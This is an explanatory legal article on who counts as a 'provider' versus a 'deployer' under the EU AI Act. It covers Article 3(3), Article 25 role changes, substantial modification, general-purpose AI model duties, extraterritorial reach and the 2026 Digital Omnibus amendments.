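# "Provider" in the EU AI Act: who counts as placing AI on the market

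## What is a provider, and how does it differ from a deployer?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. The Act bans a few practices. It sets strict product rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and lighter transparency rules for chatbots and for tools that generate text, images, audio or video. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that many different products run on.

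A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. There are six roles (provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor), and most duties fall on the provider. Roughly, the provider develops the AI, or pays someone else to develop it, and brings it to the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. If a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the hospital is the deployer and the company that made and sold the program is the provider. A company that mistakes its role may breach its duties, and according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, fines for breaching most of them run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

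In the German text of the Act, the provider is the *Anbieter* and the deployer is the *Betreiber*; in the French, they are the *fournisseur* and the *déployeur*. Translators often turn *Betreiber* back into English as "operator", which is misleading because "operator" in the English text is the collective name for all six roles.

The Act distinguishes between AI systems and AI models throughout. Under Article 3(1), an AI system works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained component inside a system. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, models are essential parts of AI systems but need something more, such as a user interface, to become systems. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses a GPT model to write its answers. A company can be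 the provider of a system, a model or both.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed many duties but did not change the definitions of provider and deployer. The *Article 3* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu compares the old and new text and shows only three changes to the first 68 definitions: a narrower definition of "safety component" and two new entries on company size.

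### The definition in Article 3(3)

A provider is any person, company or public body that develops an AI system or general-purpose AI model, or pays someone else to develop one, and then places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Putting an AI system into service under that name or trademark also counts. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definition from the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

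A company that has an AI system developed for it and launches it as its own is the provider, even if it employs no engineers. *Actors*, a guide to the roles from Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, RTR, explains that a provider may outsource training, testing or software integration but remains responsible for the provider's duties. It therefore needs contracts that secure the necessary information and cooperation from its suppliers.

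If a software house builds a custom system for a client that launches it under its own brand, the client is the provider because the system comes out under the client's name. An importer may well be the company that first brings a foreign system onto the EU market, but it is not the provider because the system carries the foreign maker's name.

An app has a provider whether it is free or paid. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or come under the transparency rules of Article 50, as open-source chatbots usually do.

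### Placing on the market and putting into service

Developing AI does not by itself make someone a provider. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer becomes a provider by taking one of two further steps.

Under Article 3(9), placing on the market means making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A distributor that later resells the product therefore makes it available but does not place it on the market.

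The form of supply does not matter. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, reports the Commission's view that access through an API (a connection through which one program calls another) counts, as do cloud services, downloads, physical copies and AI embedded in a physical product. RTR applies general EU market surveillance law to decide whether a foreign website offers something on the EU market. Under that law, the offer must target end users in the EU. Delivery areas, languages and means of payment are evidence of targeting, but it is not enough that someone in the EU can open the website.

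Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies. The system can be supplied directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. Own use matters because a company that builds a tool for itself supplies it to nobody else and so doesn't place it on the market. If only placing on the market counted, a bank could build its own credit-scoring system, run it on thousands of customers and never become a provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company or public authority that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service for its own use, under its own name, is also a provider.

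This trigger applies only to AI systems. Article 3(3) refers to putting "the AI system" into service, and Article 3(11) does not mention models. A general-purpose model therefore has a provider only once someone places it on the market, though the Act has special rules for some models that their developers use internally.

Both triggers come from EU product law, where they determine when the rules for products such as toys, lifts or medical devices start to apply. The standard explanation is the Commission's handbook on product rules, the *Blue Guide* (2022), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The Commission refers readers of its AI guidelines to it for these concepts. The *Blue Guide* describes the New Legislative Framework, a set of laws from 2008 that gave EU product legislation common definitions and the common roles of manufacturer, importer and distributor. The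 AI Act's provider has the role of the manufacturer, and even the wording of the definitions is close. Under the Lifts Directive, which RTR quotes, a manufacturer makes a safety component for lifts, or has one designed or made, and markets it under its own name or trademark.

The first supply matters partly because, according to the *Blue Guide*, authorities judge a product by the legal requirements that applied when it was first made available. The date can therefore decide which rules the product has to meet. The guide also explains that the concept of making available helps authorities trace a faulty product back along the supply chain to its manufacturer. The law firm Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) indicates that only some EU product laws cover putting into service. The AI Act is one of them.

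The *Blue Guide* is about industrial products, however, and is harder to apply to software, because a provider may update a chatbot every week, whereas a lift leaves the factory once. The European Commission's guidelines on AI are closer to the subject but are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, postponed formal adoption of the transparency guidelines until all the translations were ready. By November, the Commission's page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) had nearly all the translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

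### The deployer

Under Article 3(4), a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act does not define authority, but the Commission takes it to mean responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used, including its outputs. A deployer does not need technical control, so a company that types instructions into a cloud service it cannot reprogram is still the deployer if it decides what to use the service for.

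On this reading, an employee who uses the firm's AI tools on the firm's instructions is not a separate deployer, and neither is a freelancer who works on the firm's behalf and under its control. If a company commissions an advertisement and leaves it to the agency whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer, not the company. Online platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's AI-generated content are not deployers either.

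According to the European Commission's FAQ page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the exception for private use leaves a person who makes deepfakes in a private capacity outside the Act, even if they post them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money that way is a deployer. The exception does not cover the provider, which must mark its image generator's output even when the customer's use is private.

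One organisation can be both the provider and the deployer of the same system. A company that builds a tool and then uses it is normally both.

### Two firms and their chatbots

Suppose a furniture retailer in Lyon pays a contractor to build a customer service chatbot and runs it on its website under the retailer's brand. A hotel chain in Vienna instead subscribes to a chatbot that the vendor sells under the vendor's own name. Customers of the two firms may hardly notice a difference, but under the AI Act the retailer is a provider and the hotel chain is only a deployer.

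The retailer has had an AI system developed and put it into service for its own use under its own name. It is the provider, and since it also uses the chatbot in its business, it is the deployer as well. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the retailer is also what the Act calls a downstream provider. The contractor is not the provider, although the answer could change if the contractor supplied the chatbot under its own trademark. In the hotel chain's case the vendor is the provider and the hotel chain is only a deployer. (If the hotel chain put its own brand on the product, it would raise a separate question about rebranding.)

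Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. As provider, the retailer must ensure under Article 50(1) that the chatbot is designed to inform customers, at the latest when the conversation starts, that they are dealing with an AI system. It can skip this only where the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and the Commission wants companies to read this exception narrowly. Under Article 50(2), the retailer must also ensure that the chatbot's text carries a machine-readable mark so that software can detect its origin. Providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking.

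The vendor of the hotel chain's chatbot has both of these duties. Deployers have their own duties under Article 50(3) and (4). They must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and they must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A chatbot that answers questions about breakfast times does none of these things, so the hotel chain has no duties under Article 50. If the chain switched on a feature that inferred callers' moods from their voices, it would have to tell the callers.

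Providers and deployers share one small duty under Article 4, which is to support the AI literacy of their staff. Before the Omnibus, they had the heavier duty of ensuring a sufficient level of literacy.

### High-risk systems

The roles differ most for high-risk systems. Article 16 lists the provider's duties and Article 26 the deployer's, and on several subjects these duties complement each other.

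| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the system ready | Meet the Act's design requirements, run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment and affix the CE marking | Use the system according to the provider's instructions |
| Human oversight | Build in the means for people to oversee the system | Assign competent, trained people with the authority to do so |
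| Data | Control the quality of training, validation and testing data | Keep input data relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls it |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system | Suspend use if a risk appears, and inform the provider and the authorities |
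| People affected | Put its name and contact details on the system or its documents | Inform workers before using the system at work, and inform people about whom it helps to make certain decisions |

The provider works on the product, mostly before release, while the deployer handles one particular use of it afterwards. For example, an employer using a recruitment tool (the deployer) cannot fix a badly chosen training set, and the tool's vendor (the provider) cannot see whether the employer's staff simply accept every ranking it produces.

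None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox sets out in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The legislators gave their reasons for the delay in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. The technical standards meant to help providers comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies, and this made compliance more burdensome than expected.

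### How the wording changed

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 called the deployer the "user". It also defined a provider differently, as someone who developed an AI system, or had one developed, "with a view to" placing it on the market or putting it into service. The definition did not include general-purpose models.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the Commission's phrase "with a view to" in its position of 6 December 2022, so that a provider had to actually place the system on the market or put it into service. The European Parliament kept the phrase in its position of 14 June 2023 but replaced "user" with "deployer". The negotiators reached agreement in December 2023 (European Sources Online gives the dates). The final text follows the Council's definition of a provider, adds general-purpose AI models to it, and uses Parliament's term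 "deployer". Parliament had proposed duties for providers of "foundation models", a similar category, but had not added them to the definition of a provider.

Without the phrase "with a view to", the definition depends on what a company does rather than what it intends. A start-up halfway through building a product it hoped to sell was arguably already a provider under the 2021 wording, whereas under the final wording it becomes one on release. The practical effect is probably modest, since the 2021 proposal already applied only to providers that placed systems on the market or put them into service. But the change makes the definition consistent with the exclusion for research and development before release.

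Replacing "user" with "deployer" barely changed the substance of the role. Its main benefit is clarity. A patient who types symptoms into a hospital's chatbot is a user in the ordinary sense, but under the 2021 text the legal "user" was the hospital. RTR points out that the final Act still refers to "end-users" and "business users" in places, without defining them. The recitals do not explain either change, so these reasons are inferences from the result.

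### Reach beyond the EU

Under Article 2(1), a provider comes under the Act mainly by placing an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or by putting a system into service there, wherever the provider is based. For deployers, the main test is whether they are based in the EU.

Article 2(1)(c) also extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". For example, a Dutch employer might hire a recruitment agency in India to shortlist applicants. The agency ranks them with a program that an American company sells only in Asia, then emails the list to the employer. Nobody has supplied the program in the EU, but the employer uses its output there, so the Act covers the agency as a deployer. Recital 22 describes a similar arrangement and gives the reason for the rule, which is to stop EU companies from avoiding the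 Act by sending the work abroad.

The wording of Article 2(1)(c) seems to cover the American company too, even if it has never heard of the Dutch employer. Recital 22 is narrower and refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. The Commission leans towards the narrower reading in its transparency guidelines. It writes that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring foreign providers of chatbots and generative tools under the transparency duties. It treats foreign deployers similarly. A company abroad that makes a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown in the EU is covered, but a company whose content reaches Europeans through channels it could neither foresee nor control is not. This guidance applies only to Article 50, and it is less certain whether the same limit holds for high-risk systems.

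Read literally, Article 3(3) makes a company a provider only if it has placed AI on the EU market or put it into service in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) would then apply to hardly any foreign providers, leaving half of that rule with almost no effect. The Commission evidently reads the definition more broadly, since its guidelines discuss foreign providers whose systems have never been on the EU market. Its reading is more sensible because it avoids that result, but no court has confirmed it.

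The output rule applies only to AI systems. A foreign developer of a general-purpose model comes under the Act as that model's provider only if it places the model on the EU market, and it must then normally appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

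## When does someone else become the provider of an AI system?

Many companies that sell AI products do not train their own models. The maker of a legal research tool, for example, might license a large model from another company and build an interface and a document database around it. The Act calls the toolmaker a downstream provider, which Article 3(68) defines as the provider of an AI system that has an AI model built into it, whether the model is its own or another company's. The toolmaker has a provider's duties for the tool. The company that placed the model on the market keeps the duties for the model, unless the toolmaker changes the model enough to become a model provider too.

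The toolmaker is a provider in the ordinary sense because it has developed a system and markets it under its own name. Article 25 covers a less obvious case, where a company takes over a finished system that already has a provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the text in force since July 2026.

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

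- (a) puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- (b) makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- (c) changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

In each case the result is a high-risk system, and the company can become its provider without meaning to. Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, so it does not apply before December 2027.

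### Putting a new name on a system

If a recruitment agency licenses a vendor's candidate-screening software and sells it to employers under its own brand, the agency becomes the provider, even if it hasn't changed the software.

Article 25(1)(a), unlike triggers (b) and (c), applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. The agency and the vendor can therefore agree that the vendor will keep handling the conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and the technical documentation. It is less clear whether such a contract also decides whom the authorities can hold responsible. The wording could mean that the vendor remains answerable as provider, but private contracts do not normally bind public authorities, and customers see only the agency's name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines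 on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the proviso in a footnote without explaining it. A cautious agency would assume that it is still answerable and use the contract to secure the vendor's help.

Article 25(1)(a) also does not apply if the Viennese hotel chain from the earlier example puts its own brand on the vendor's customer service chatbot, because the chatbot is not high-risk. Only Article 3(3) could make the chain a provider. Read literally, it does not, because the chain neither developed the chatbot nor had it developed. It subscribed to a finished product that the vendor had already placed on the market. Article 25(1)(a) supports this reading, since lawmakers would hardly have needed a special rule if a new label were always enough under Article 3(3). On this reading, the vendor would keep its duties under Article 50 even though the chatbot carries the chain's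 brand.

If the vendor builds the chatbot to the chain's order, however, the chain is the provider, like the retailer in Lyon. White-label products are harder to classify. Some vendors sell nothing under their own name and supply a generic chatbot that each customer brands and configures. Whether the customer has "had it developed" is a question of degree that the Act does not settle.

Article 25(3) has a similar rule for manufacturers of regulated products. If a company that makes ventilators buys an AI safety component, it becomes the provider of that component when it markets the component with its ventilators under its own name, or when the component later goes into service under that name. The rule covers only high-risk safety components in products under the safety laws listed in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

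The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the rule by moving machinery to Section B, where Article 25 does not apply. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already protect people well enough for it to limit certain AI Act duties, including those in Article 25.

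### Substantial modification

A change to a high-risk system after release is a substantial modification under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment. Any other person or company that makes such a change becomes the provider and must see to the assessment.

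Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and recorded them in the technical documentation. A screening tool may therefore adjust itself to recruiters' feedback within the planned limits, but a change beyond those limits can still be a substantial modification.

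*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. If the vendor did not anticipate these changes in its original assessment, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

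Schnurr then varies the case to show how soon the answer becomes uncertain:

- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones.
- It regularly retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the results for different demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings screen.
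- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly.

The first three changes could make the retailer a provider. The vendor makes the last change and is already the provider, so the only question is whether the change requires a new assessment. Much depends on what the vendor foresaw. If it tested a range of scoring weights and documented the results, a retailer that stays within that range has probably not made a substantial modification. Schnurr points out that vendors can therefore choose between a broad initial assessment, which takes them more work at the start, and a narrow one, which makes customers more likely to need a new assessment later.

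The concept of "substantial modification" comes from EU product law. Under the *Blue Guide*, a modified product counts as new if its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and the hazard is different or the risk greater. Article 3(23) of the AI Act does not expressly require a greater risk. The *Blue Guide* also allows companies to skip repeat tests on anything the modification does not affect. A new assessment of an AI system would be less burdensome if authorities took the same approach.

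Small updates can add up to a substantial change, even if none is substantial by itself. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks of their combined effect, though these would create more work for companies. He also describes a hospital where one system gives patients a risk score and another uses that score to decide when to alert the ward staff. A planned update to the first system can make the second less reliable, although nobody has changed the second directly. Article 3(23) is about changes to a single system, so it's hard to say who, if anyone, has modified the second one.

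Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are subject to a different test. Under the Omnibus's recitals, companies can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

### A new purpose

A company can become a provider under Article 25(1)(c) just by changing an AI system's purpose, without altering any software. In Schnurr's clearest example, a company licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a recruitment tool on it. The tool sends the chatbot a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt the company has written, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking tools among its examples of high-risk systems. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed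 the chatbot's purpose.

One could also argue that the company is a provider under Article 3(3), since it has developed a new tool and put it into service under its own name. This is the natural basis if the company builds directly on a model rather than a finished chatbot, because there is no existing system whose purpose it could change. The company's duties are much the same on either basis, but the choice may affect how much help it can demand from the chatbot's vendor.

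### What the first provider and suppliers owe

Under Article 25(2), the original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" when any of the three triggers in Article 25(1) applies. It remains the provider of the versions its other customers use. It must cooperate with the new provider, which may need information that only the original provider has.

The 2024 text did not specify how far this help had to go, and Schnurr, writing shortly before the Omnibus became law, asked for guidance on it. The amended Article 25(2) now lists what the first provider must supply where relevant:

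- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

These duties do not override the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property.

The first provider has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. For example, a chatbot vendor could forbid customers to use its product for recruitment. A customer that builds a CV-ranking tool on it anyway may become the provider but have no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs for the conformity assessment. The exception makes little sense for systems that are already high-risk, so it presumably matters only when someone changes a system's purpose.

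The exception is also badly drafted. Under it, none of Article 25(2) applies, including the sentence that ends the first provider's role. Read literally, the exception would leave a vendor that had forbidden high-risk uses as a provider alongside the customer that ignored the ban. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, since the exception then mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation. Schnurr also raises practical problems. The Act does not specify where a vendor must state the restriction or whether it must back it up with technical safeguards. It also does not seem to require the customer to tell the vendor about the change, and a vendor with thousands of customers may never find out.

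Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts and services to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies, so the rule now expressly covers a company whose model runs inside a CV-ranking tool. Separate rules also require model providers to give system builders certain documents. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms for some of these agreements.

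Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components, such as a programming library, publicly available under a free and open-source licence need no written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that uses them. This exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so the developer of an open general-purpose model needs such an agreement even though it may have no contact with the people who download the model.

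Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk uses. Schnurr asked whether such a vendor might still have to help as a supplier, and the amended text does not settle this. If the CV-ranking tool is legally the vendor's chatbot with a new purpose, the vendor's ban on high-risk uses relieves it of its duties under Article 25(2). If the tool is a new system with the chatbot as a component, the vendor may still have to help under Article 25(4).

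### When staff use a general assistant for recruitment

In Schnurr's next example, a company licenses a general AI assistant for all its employees. The HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr doubts whether Article 25(1)(c) gives a clear answer here. He has the same doubt about university teachers who have an assistant draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the answers by hand.

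The definition of intended purpose favours the employer, because it refers to the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A recruiter who pastes a CV into the assistant changes none of these. But if only documents counted, an employer could escape the provider's duties by writing nothing down. A sensible test would be whether the organisation decided on the new use. Under that test, an employer that tells its recruiters to rank applicants with the assistant has given it a new purpose, but one employee's occasional use does not change its purpose. The Act does not include this test, and Schnurr wants the Commission to address systems that gradually come to be used for high-risk purposes through the everyday actions of staff.

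He warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. A firm with twenty employees might need a quality management system and a conformity assessment for a product whose training data it had never seen, because its office manager had used the product to summarise some CVs. The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies that sell general assistants, or use them widely, have an interest in a high threshold. CERRE states that the views are the author's own and that its members are not responsible for them.

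*Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, is stricter. It lists using general-purpose tools for a high-risk purpose as one way an organisation can become a provider, even if it has developed nothing. One argument for the stricter view is that an applicant can miss out on a job because of a misleading comparison, whether it comes from a general assistant or a specialised product. Another is that if the vendor has excluded recruitment and the employer is only the deployer of an ordinary assistant, nobody has to meet the high-risk requirements.

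Under Article 6(3), a system used in an area listed in Annex III may fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. A plain CV summary might qualify, but the exception is harder to justify for a comparison that influences who gets an interview. In one of its recruitment examples, the European Commission rejects the exception because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system whose output heavily influences which candidates advance may still be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The strict reading is therefore more convincing for comparisons and rankings than for summaries.

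AI agents raise a further problem, because they can plan and use other software with little supervision. A manager might ask an agent to clear a crowded inbox, and the agent might rank the job applications it finds there. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases, since nobody has deliberately given the agent a high-risk purpose. The employer's choice to give it access to the inbox does not amount to giving it such a purpose. It is unclear whether the vendor, the employer or neither would be the provider of a high-risk system.

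The European Commission's draft on high-risk classification, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, would place more responsibility on vendors. If a vendor presents a general-purpose system as suitable for a broad range of uses and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted those uses. DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, since many vendors advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and decisions by public authorities.

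This could also settle the HR department's position. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If the assistant is high-risk because of how its vendor presents it, an employer that uses it on CVs has not made it high-risk and remains a deployer. The vendor's sales material may then matter more than what the HR staff do. If the vendor has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, it remains uncertain whether the employer becomes a provider.

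The draft is not binding, and it leaves the details of Article 25 to separate guidelines that the Commission was still preparing in May. Article 96 requires guidance on both Article 25 and substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). As of early December 2026, a year before the rules start to apply to recruitment tools, the Commission does not appear to have published either set of guidelines.

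## Who is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and what must it do?

The rules for general-purpose AI models already apply, unlike those for high-risk systems. Model providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A company that has trained a model therefore needs to know whether the model is general-purpose and whether the company is its provider.

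The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest official answer. Only the EU Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Which models count

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. The definition contains no numbers, so the Commission uses the rule of thumb that a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Language includes speech and computer code.

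The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By that estimate, a model with one billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with seven billion crosses it after about 2.4 trillion. The category therefore includes many models far smaller than those behind the best-known chatbots.

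A model that only transcribes speech, sharpens images or composes music is too narrow to count as general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. A model below the compute threshold still counts if it is unusually versatile. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but developers can estimate it fairly easily.

### Who the provider is

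The European Commission applies the definition in Article 3(3) to several common arrangements.

| Situation | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A company commissions a model from a contractor and releases it | The company |
| A developer uploads its model to another firm's online repository | The developer |
| A consortium has a model developed and releases it | Usually the coordinator, but sometimes the consortium itself |
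| A developer builds its model into its own product and releases the product | The developer, which also has a system provider's duties |
| A developer supplies its model in the EU to a company that builds a product on it | The developer |
| A developer supplies its model outside the EU, and another company brings it to the EU inside a product | The developer, unless it clearly excluded the EU market. In that case, the other company |

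A developer that offers its model only inside its own chatbot still has the duties of a model provider, because releasing the chatbot also places the model on the market.

Suppose a Korean developer licenses a model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into a translation program and sells the program in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the program is. The Korean developer is then the model's provider, even if it has never done business in Europe. The developer can avoid this by ruling out "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in products meant for the EU. If the Canadian firm sells the program in France anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider.

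This is difficult to reconcile with Article 3(3), because the Canadian firm neither developed the model nor had it developed. The Commission reasons that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act. Without such a rule, a model could reach European users with no provider. But the Canadian firm would have to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it may never have seen, so it would do better to choose another model.

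### Models used only inside a company

Placing a model on the market means supplying it, but the European Commission also includes some models that a company uses only internally. These models count if the company uses them in a process that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. On this view, an insurer that trained its own large model and used it to decide claims would be a model provider.

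The wording of the Act favours the insurer. Supply normally involves two parties, and the Act's rule on own use covers only AI systems.

The Commission's view rests on Recital 97, under which a developer's own model should count as placed on the market once the developer puts a system containing it into service. Putting into service includes own use. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, an exemption that would be pointless if internal use never counted. But a recital cannot override the articles, so a company that challenged the Commission's reading in court would have a serious argument.

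Even if the Commission is right, the exemption's limits are vague. Schnurr points out that a model used in the back office may gradually start to support a service for customers, which could end the exemption. The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, the most advanced category, even if the developer uses them only internally.

### Trials and previews before release

Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release, does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr describes three common practices that are hard to classify:

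- putting an unreleased model on a public comparison site such as LMArena, where visitors rate the answers of competing models;
- sending some users of an existing product to a new version, to compare it with the old one (an A/B test);
- giving selected business customers a private preview.

In all three, people outside the company use the model. A private preview can give customers API access or a copy on their own computers, and the Commission lists both as ways of placing a model on the market. Schnurr warns that too generous an exemption could undermine the Act. A developer could call its release a preview and delay its duties for months.

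On the other hand, developers test and update their models constantly, and outside users give them feedback they cannot get in the laboratory. If every such test counted as placing the model on the market, the full set of duties would apply each time. Article 60 gives providers of high-risk systems a supervised way to test in real-world conditions, but Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. The Act also defines testing in real-world conditions as testing an AI *system* for its intended purpose, so the exception in Article 2(8) may not cover models. The Blue Guide also supports the developers' position, since it does not treat handing over pre-production units for testing as placing on the market.

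The three practices should probably be treated differently. The Commission regards all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so an A/B test of an update to a released model comes too late for Article 2(8), which exempts only testing before release. A preview for a paying customer that already uses the model in its business looks much like a sale. A short trial on a comparison site is the most likely of the three to count as testing. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle the matter, and Schnurr wants the Commission to address it.

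### Duties of every model provider

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, data and energy use, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build systems on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
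- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers must offer the information for system builders without waiting for a request, according to the European Commission. It includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its input and output formats and the origin of its training data. The maker of a legal research tool, for example, needs this information to know what the underlying model can do reliably.

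Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before placing its model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the AI Office on the provider's behalf. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaching its duties, it must end the mandate and inform the AI Office. Article 22 has a similar rule for non-EU providers of high-risk systems, whose representatives deal mainly with national authorities. That rule will apply when the other high-risk rules do.

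### Models with systemic risk

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. Developers reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. The notification may therefore be due before the model exists.

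The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite its size. Its best argument is probably that the model is no longer among the most advanced, since the Commission accepts that this standard rises over time. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because a provider that needs them still has a risk to manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

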